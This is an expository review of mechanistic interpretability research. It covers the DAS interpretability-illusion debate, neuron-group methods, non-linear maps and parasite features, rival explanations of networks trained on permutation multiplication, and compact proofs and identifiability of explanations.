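*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten new methods submitted to the workshop. Combining several circuit-finding methods raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the task with two names to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best earlier gradient method. But a circuit that behaved exactly like the model would have a ratio of 1, so these circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference. The combination was no better than the gradient method in distance from the model, which was 0.03 for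 both.

In the other track, one team added nonlinear steps to the training of DAS. The simpler version of its method raised average accuracy on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation, like a flexible enough probe, may learn to compute the variable itself, and a high score would then be weak evidence about the model. Extra flexibility did not raise every score, since the more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one on RAVEL, and the simpler one brought no improvement on the carry. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't replace a control with a variable that the model is known to lack.

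*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, which learns its features without labels and then selects among them with a mask, as MIB does for SAEs. On the multiple-choice and city tasks, MFA consistently beat earlier unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. The weak results for SAEs therefore don't show that learning features without labels can't work.

### Neuron groups in image classifiers

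A DAS direction usually gives some weight to every neuron in the layer, so it doesn't provide a short list of neurons to inspect. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image classifiers that returns such lists. The method starts from a target neuron and finds the 50 image patches that activate it most. It then uses gradients to pick the neurons in the previous layer, usually 16, that contribute most to the target's activation on those patches. It sorts each of these neurons' own top patches into clusters of similar images, then groups neurons that have similar clusters. A polysemantic neuron can therefore belong to several groups.

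The first test was whether removing the chosen neurons changes what the target responds to:

overlap = (patches in the target's top 50 both before and after removal) / 50

A low overlap means the removed neurons mattered. For each of 50 target neurons, Cao and colleagues compared the chosen neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. They did this at three sizes, for a total of 15,000 comparisons per layer. In every layer they tested, the chosen neurons gave a lower overlap on average, and the few random sets that gave an even lower overlap did so by a very small margin.

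They then removed the chosen neurons for 50 image classes and measured the classifier's accuracy. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had a minimal effect. Keeping only the chosen neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

Random neurons are a weak baseline, since many of them probably do little for the class. NeurFlow's overlap was lower than that of a stricter baseline, which picks the neurons with the largest weights into the target, by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and by only 0.013 in GoogLeNet. These experiments also test the selection of neurons more than their division into groups. A case study of images that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees is more relevant to the grouping. NeurFlow found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Removing the petal or background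 group changed the predictions drastically, while removing random neurons hardly affected them. The images whose "bee" score fell most when a group was removed also showed that group's feature. This supports the labels, though the case study covers only a few groups.

### Neuron groups in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They record the activations of one neuron layer in a table *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

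*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* represents a group of neurons. It gives each neuron a positive or negative weight, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. *Y* gives the strength of each group on each token, and these strengths can't be negative. Like an SAE, the method describes activations as a sum of a few patterns, but *Y* also shows which tokens shaped each group.

GPT-4o mini described each group from its strongest tokens, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The detection score was the logarithm of a ratio, the average match between activations and the group on the fitting sentences divided by the average match on the neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups scored above zero, which means only that they matched the fitting sentences better. The groups scored about as well as large public SAEs and better than SAEs of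 the same size trained on the same text.

For the steering test, the researchers strengthened a group while the model continued the words "I think that". They sampled 112 continuations for each group, at seven strengths and in both directions, and GPT-4o mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Only the best setting counted. The groups beat SAE features in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. GPT-4o mini's ratings agreed fairly well with people's on 50 examples (rank correlation 0.8). But for later layers, every method's descriptions came from the tokens that each feature makes more likely, so the test partly checks whether a feature promotes words it was already known to promote.

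The most informative experiment tests neurons for the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The groups for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified the shared neurons and each day's own neurons separately, and measured how the model's score for each day as the next token changed. Four of the days are enough to show the pattern.

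| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

The core promotes every day, and the other neurons mostly promote their own day and suppress the rest. The claim "These neurons represent Monday" is therefore true of the core and the Monday neurons together but false of the core alone, even though the core raises the score for "Monday" more than the Monday neurons do. Only comparing Monday with the other days reveals this. RAVEL checks the attributes that should stay the same for the same reason. However, amplifying these neurons cannot show how much the model relies on them when it writes about Mondays.

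The method has so far produced at most 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the tens of thousands of features in a large SAE. The researchers have not yet tested whether it still finds clear groups when it produces thousands.

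## When changing the wrong neurons gives the right result

DAS finds a direction by training on swaps, so it accepts any direction that changes the answers as the explanation predicts. A network can contain such a direction without ever using it. Take a network with one input *x* and three neurons:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = sign of (*h*₃ + 3*h*₂)

Nothing downstream uses *h*₁, and *h*₂ is 0 on every input, so *x* reaches the output only through *h*₃. Let the base be *x* = −1 and the source *x* = 1. A swap that transfers *x* should change the output from −1 to 1.

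| Swapped | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₃ + 3*h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *h*₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *h*₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂, both in full | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *h*₃ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal-weight direction of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The equal-weight direction is *u* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). Its value is −0.71 on the base and 0.71 on the source, and the difference comes entirely from *h*₁. But the swap adds this difference along *u*, which raises both neurons by 1. Raising *h*₁ has no effect on the output, which flips because *h*₂ rises to 1, a value it never takes on any real input. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together carry *x*.

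### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this mechanism and argue that it occurs in language models. They call a direction disconnected if changing it never affects the output, like *h*₁. A dormant direction, like *h*₂, could affect the output but hardly varies across the inputs. Let *d* be a disconnected direction and *e* a dormant one at right angles to it, both of length 1, and let *W* be the weights through which the rest of the network reads the layer. A swap along their equal-weight combination then has the effect

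change in what the network reads = ½ (*d* · *h*(*s*) − *d* · *h*(*b*)) *We*

In the example, this is ½ × 2 × 3 = 3, which raises the sum from −1 to 2. Information from the disconnected direction affects the result through the dormant one.

Neuron layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, but they affect the rest of the model only by adding to the 768 numbers it keeps for each token. The neurons' activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the model's output.

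Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which it completes with "Mary". According to earlier work, some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but contribute very little to the task. The researchers ran DAS on these neurons and, separately, on the running list just after them, each time searching for one direction that carries the repeated name's position. They tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

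Each swap used a source with the two names in the opposite order, so success means that the model now prefers the wrong name. The model's preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. It averaged about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The score is

reduction = 1 − (preference after the swap) / (preference before)

A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

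| Swapped | Reduction | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the neurons behaves like the equal-weight direction in the small network. Swapping it moves the model almost halfway to the wrong name, but swapping the entire layer slightly strengthens the right one. Most of the effect also disappears without the disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the running list keeps nearly all its effect in the same test. (That test is rougher, because the later layers between them read every direction in the running list. The researchers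 counted as disconnected whatever three important heads ignore.)

Makelov and colleagues expect such false directions in every neuron layer between two communicating components. The layer receives the signal, so its activations differ between the two kinds of input, and some combination of its neurons can always write the signal back to the running list. Both can be true even if the layer does nothing useful. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

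The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Replacing its activation along one direction in a neuron layer with the value from a prompt about the Colosseum could make it answer "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the entire layer hardly changed how much the model favored "Paris" over "Rome".

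This bears on ROME, a method for editing facts by changing the output weights of one neuron layer. The edit adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, in proportion to a weighted sum of its neurons, much as a swap along a direction does. Makelov and colleagues approximated the edits by interventions along a single direction, which worked well in layers 20 to 35. They measured success by

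rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)

Without the disconnected part, every score was below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact. Other researchers had already found that ROME works in layers that supposedly don't store the fact, and dormant pathways could explain why.

### Is it an illusion?

The paper calls these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check for a disconnected part can also rule out a correct direction.

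Their example uses Makelov and colleagues' toy network, with the output set to 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The correct direction is *h*₃, or (0, 0, 1). Every direction at right angles to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected, because moving along it doesn't change the output. Removing the disconnected part of *h*₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, swapping along *h*₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the remaining part changes it only to 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost.

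This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' swaps, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but recomputing the swap gives the opposite result. Rescaling doesn't fix the check, though, because the false direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one does. The check can't separate true directions from false ones in a network whose output depends on only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the neuron layers' outputs have 768 dimensions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore.

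The toy network's output can also be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, since 2*h*₂ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂). On this description, the network carries *x* by three routes, two of which cancel, and the swap changes only one of those two. Both descriptions fit the network's behavior on every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues accept this and admit that it is hard to define a network's true explanation. They still think cancellation is the less likely account of GPT-2, because it would have to occur in nearly every neuron layer between two communicating components, even though researchers usually find that few components matter for a given task. It would also have to occur in layers with random weights.

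Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They got nearly the same results for name completion, with swaps succeeding about 70% of the time in the running list and 4% in the neurons. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, which would not have misled a careful user of DAS. They add that the reduction score can be high even when no answer changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it has halved, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

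The facts experiment is weaker because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues show that the low accuracy was itself a warning and that a disconnected part does not prove a direction false. But their reply does not refute the main point, that a swap can change an answer through a route the network does not normally use. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but the result for the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that the layer 8 neurons carry the information GPT-2 uses to pick a name.

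### Checking the natural pathway

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, applies the problem to SAE features. In its example, the output is *h*₂ + *h*₃, the source activations are (2, 0, 1) and the base activations are (0, 0, 0). Swapping in the source's value along the equal-weight direction of *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives (1, 1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, as it should, but *h*₃, which normally carries the difference, is still 0.

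A feature that reads *h*₁ + *h*₂ would also distinguish the two inputs, so it could get a good label and pass an intervention test even though the model uses a different route. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend checking whether the swap changed the natural pathway, and testing the disconnected and dormant parts separately. In this example, swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect, which shows that the feature doesn't match the route the model uses.

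The check requires some prior knowledge of the pathway. Makelov and colleagues had this knowledge for name completion because earlier work had identified the heads on both sides of layer 8. They confirmed that the earlier heads write to the DAS direction in the running list. They also calculated the direction that most affects the later heads' choice of name. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

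Without this knowledge, a researcher can at least swap the whole component and compare the results. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the running list instead of inside a neuron layer. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through that list, so no signal at that token can bypass the swap.

### Maps that can match anything

DAS only rotates the activations, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the map from neurons to the steps of an explanation to be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match between a network and an algorithm then always exists, under five assumptions:

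- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer can result from some set of activations.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the information condition. The answer condition can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

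For example, suppose a model answers 91 to 27 + 64, and somebody claims that it first works out whether to carry a one. The activations identify the prompt, so a complicated enough map can recover the two numbers from them, compute the carry itself and store it in a coordinate. When the researcher changes this coordinate to "no carry", the reverse map can produce activations that make the later layers answer 81. The test then succeeds even if the model never computes a carry.

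The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They first returned to the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the results for the two pairs were no longer available there. With the more powerful map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the test no longer indicated where the network stores these results. Accuracy with this map also exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

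They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was again to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and the proposed intermediate step recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learn this task, but the map reached about 100% on untrained models of every size. Heap and colleagues had found that random networks can produce good labels, and this experiment found that they can also produce successful interventions.

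### Limiting the map and testing it on new names

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the most complex map was almost perfect from the start of training, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task. Rotations therefore seem to reveal more about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The accuracy of rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

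Limiting the map to rotations also assumes that models store concepts along directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues see more evidence for non-linear storage, including work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what counts as non-linear, since a circle lies in a plane, and a method that swaps two directions at once can swap the whole plane.

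Researchers faced the same choice about how complex a probe should be. They tried penalising complex probes, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and comparing the results with those on arbitrary control tasks. None of these settled the question, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled answer for maps either.

Testing the map on new inputs is more promising. In another experiment on name completion, accuracy was low on test sentences that used none of the names in the training sentences. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general step in the model's computation. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the maps that scored almost 100% on untrained models had also passed on held-out sentences.

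### False features from linear maps

Simple maps can mislead too, as later work by some of the same researchers shows. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of directions in which the first separates the inputs by some property and the second controls an unrelated output. A map can link the two, so that a swap reads the property from the first direction and writes to the second. Makelov and colleagues' false directions are a special case. In the general case, the first direction may be used elsewhere in the model, and the second may be active on ordinary inputs.

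To show this, they chose a rule that no competent English model follows, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". They trained a map on Pythia 1B that rotates the activations and then stretches or skews two of the new coordinates. Swapping one coordinate then made the verb's number follow the subject's gender. Rotation alone had a weaker effect. Stretching helps because it can amplify the change. If *h*₂ had a weight of 0.5 in the three-neuron example, the ordinary swap would raise the sum only from −1 to −0.5, and the output would not flip.

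The researchers prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and inputs with the same property lie close enough together along the separating direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The rule about gender is implausible, but the same method also produced a plausible explanation. In the MIB benchmark, DAS had little success in finding the carry in two-digit addition. With the more flexible map, swaps in Llama-3.1 8B changed the tens digit as the explanation predicts. A researcher could easily have concluded that the map had found the carry.

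Sutter and colleagues give reasons to doubt the explanation. Removing the two directions hardly affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both for the intact model and when two random directions were removed. This is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. They could also train the map so that the same carry signal changed the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

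The third reason comes from a map of how the two directions affect the answer. The researchers moved prompts to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry separated clearly along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. All the original prompts lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The researchers repeated this for a real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs. The singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separated the inputs was also closely aligned with the one that controlled the answer.

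## Rival explanations of networks that learned group multiplication

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when it is small enough to examine completely and mathematicians fully understand its task. In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations and published different explanations of how it works. A third team later combined the two explanations and tested the result by turning it into a proof.

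### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges objects. Three objects in the order ABC have six permutations, which produce ABC, BAC, ACB, CBA, BCA and CAB. To multiply two permutations, you do one after the other. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. The result is always one of the six permutations, and each permutation can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call a set with a multiplication like this a group.

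The networks multiply permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. For a pair *x* and *y*, the network gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers *z*, and the right answer is *xy*, which means *y* first and then *x*. There is one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron has a stored number *l*(*x*) for the first input, a number *r*(*y*) for the second and an output weight *u*(*z*) for each answer:

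activation = *l*(*x*) + *r*(*y*), or 0 if the sum is negative

score of *z* = sum over neurons of *u*(*z*) × activation, plus a constant for *z*

A complete explanation has to account for all of these numbers.

### Representations

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. For example, if A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

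Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices for *x* and *y*.
2. Its neurons multiply them, which gives the matrix for *xy*.
3. For each *z*, it multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes *z* and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is called the trace.

If *z* is the right answer, undoing it leaves every object where it started, and the trace is as large as possible. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score −1, and the other three score 0.

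In their main network, the traces of two representations, the sign representation and the 4 × 4 standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 7 used only the sign representation, 119 used only the standard representation, and 2 never fired.

The matrix for *xy* accounted for only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons' activations, but the network's performance depended on it. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts for *x* alone and *y* alone had no effect. Networks trained from different random starting weights used different representations, but Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks followed the same three steps.

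### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and arrived at a different explanation. It starts from subgroups, which are sets of permutations that are groups in their own right. With three objects, doing nothing and swapping the first two places form a subgroup, because multiplying them in any order gives one of the two again. Both leave C in third place. The other four permutations form two more pairs, one that moves C to second place and one that moves it to first. These three pairs are the subgroup's cosets. (One can also sort permutations by which object ends up in a given place, which gives cosets of the other kind.)

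According to Stander and colleagues, a neuron's stored numbers depend only on which coset each input belongs to. In a smaller example with three objects, a neuron of this kind might test whether C ends up in first place. The result depends on where the first permutation puts C and which place's object the second permutation moves to first place. The table shows the stored numbers in brackets and their sums in the cells.

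| | Second takes from place 1 (−2) | Second takes from place 2 (0) | Second takes from place 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puts C in place 1 (2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First puts C in place 2 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| First puts C in place 3 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is 0 exactly when C is in first place. The neuron fires in the three cases where the sum is positive, and a second neuron with all the signs reversed fires in the three where it is negative. If either fires, C is not in first place, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that puts it there. When the network runs this test for every object and every place, the right answer is the only one whose score is never lowered.

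The main evidence is that the stored numbers vary little within a coset. Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron in 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects. For over 99% of the neurons, the variance within cosets was smaller than the neuron's overall variance, and for most of these neurons it was less than a millionth as large. Removing the few neurons that did not match any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects.

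### Why the same evidence fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation also fits the coset explanation. In the three-object example, the trace of the triangle's matrix equals the number of objects that *xy* and *z* put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer matches in all three places and scores 2, and an answer that matches in none scores −1. A network that multiplies matrices and a network that counts shared cosets can therefore produce the same scores, so the 84.8% figure is not evidence for one over the other. Neither is the damage from removing important neurons, because largely the same neurons are important in both explanations.

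The accounts differ on what happens inside the network. Stander and colleagues found no stored matrices or matrix multiplication, apart from the sign, which is just 1 or −1. The representation account also doesn't predict that neurons are constant on cosets.

Stander and colleagues also ran interventions, and all the results matched the coset account's predictions. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where 53 wraps around to 0. (This is not the Wu who defended DAS.) Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks can't be using cosets.

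| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Turn negative sums positive instead of into 0 | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention had seemed to be especially strong evidence for the coset account because it reduced the loss, which Stander and colleagues called a very strange property that the representation account does not predict. But it also reduced the loss in the other networks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly, because networks with a different mechanism also pass these tests.

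### The unified account

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. In the triangle example, every permutation moves the three corners onto one another. For five objects, the standard representation does the same with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Let ρ(*x*) be the matrix for *x*, let *b* and *b*′ be two of these points, and let *a* be a fixed direction. Up to scaling, a neuron's numbers are

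*l*(*x*) = *b* · ρ(*x*)*a*

*r*(*y*) = −*a* · ρ(*y*)*b*′

*u*(*z*) = −*b* · ρ(*z*)*b*′

The number *r*(*y*) depends only on where *y* moves the point *b*′, and *l*(*x*) depends only on which point *x* moves to *b*. The two numbers cancel if these are the same point, which happens when *xy* moves *b*′ to *b*. The output weight is lowest for exactly the answers that move *b*′ to *b*. The neuron in the table fits this pattern. Its values 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of a triangle's three corners along one side, measured from the middle of that side.

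Both earlier observations follow from this form. The numbers are constant on cosets because permutations that move a given point to the same place give the same value, and they are combinations of the entries of a single representation's matrices. Wu and colleagues also prove that any set of stored numbers with both properties must have this form, so the two teams had each described half of the same pattern.

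The new account also fills gaps in the old ones. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the values are 2, 0 and −2 rather than 3, 1 and −1 for one input and their negatives for the other, which would also make the sum zero in the right cases.

This explanation also accounts for Chughtai and colleagues' earlier finding that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. A complete mechanism needs a neuron for every pair of points. The standard representation can work with 5 points, and so with 25 neurons, but the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

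### Turning an explanation into a proof

Interventions had failed to separate the accounts, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The test is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. It converts the explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower it. A good explanation gives a high bound with little computation.

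Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that a single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proofs that use this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
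| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and shows that the model's success on these implies success on the rest. That makes it about four million times cheaper than checking everything. The last proof is another 16 times cheaper, but it has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. (Causal scrubbing fills the same gaps with values from random inputs, which is much more forgiving.)

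For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute how far its score for the right answer is ahead of the next best score.
3. Compute a limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose by differing from the ideal one.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the correct answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and the real network can lose at most 3 of that lead, the real network must be right. If it could lose 6, the pair counts as wrong, even though the network may well get it right. Under the unified account, the ideal network has the same lead on every pair, so a single run is enough for step 2.

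Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. Checking all pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an accuracy of 100%. The proof from the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average, with a bound near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The proof from the coset account guaranteed 0% every time. The time saved would grow with the size of the group, since the time needed to check all pairs rises with the cube of that size and the time needed for the proof rises with its square.

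The researchers examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the unified account. In some, the direction *a* differed between neurons, and in others, pairs of points were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. That average somewhat overstates how well the account works, because the failed proofs led the researchers to search for exceptions. Still, the failures revealed real gaps in the account. The earlier observations had not revealed them, because all 100 networks have neurons that match both cosets and representations. For some other groups, a larger share of networks did not fit, including 78% for the even permutations of five objects.

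A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one, because the proof may be at fault. In one proof by Gross and colleagues, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35% when they left out a mathematical trick for adding two quantities, although the explanation and the amount of computation stayed the same. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the coset account themselves, and they accept that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. The 0% therefore shows that the coset account, as published, leaves too much unspecified to guarantee anything, but not that it is false.

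The method is hard to apply to larger networks, mainly because a proof has to allow for small errors adding up. In the network that finds the largest number, Gross and colleagues tried replacing three matrices with simple approximations. Each replacement caused a small error, and in practice these errors mostly didn't add up. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless somebody can show why it doesn't occur. This made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. Estimating the typical error instead of the worst one would avoid this problem, but it would give up the guarantee. Their transformers had only one attention layer and no neuron layers, so a language model with dozens of layers would be much harder.

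### Counting the explanations that pass

The permutation accounts turned out to be compatible, but rival explanations need not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests ever rule out all but one explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

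Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs, *p* and *q*, is true. One can compute this function as "*p* or *q*, but not both", as "*p* without *q*, or *q* without *p*", or with dozens of other formulas.

The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign every neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. There were 536 on average and about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas and using interchange interventions to look for neurons that carry their intermediate steps. Both formulas passed with perfect accuracy, in 159 different places altogether.

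Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one place for a formula, and none had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

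These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, partly because redundant neurons make one mechanism appear as several circuits. The circuit test is also easy to pass, since "exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, and a circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks, which might reduce the number of alternative explanations, but it also has far more neurons, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, and ask anyone who believes that the problem disappears at scale to show why.

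### Choosing between explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also recommends controls with random networks, gives a general definition of the problem. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of candidate explanations and a measure of error. Each explanation *e* then has a score:

risk(*e*) = average over the questions of the error in *e*'s answer

The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A researcher can try to break the tie by allowing fewer candidates or asking more questions, especially about interventions. Asking fewer questions never helps, because every explanation that was right on all the original questions is still right on the ones that remain.

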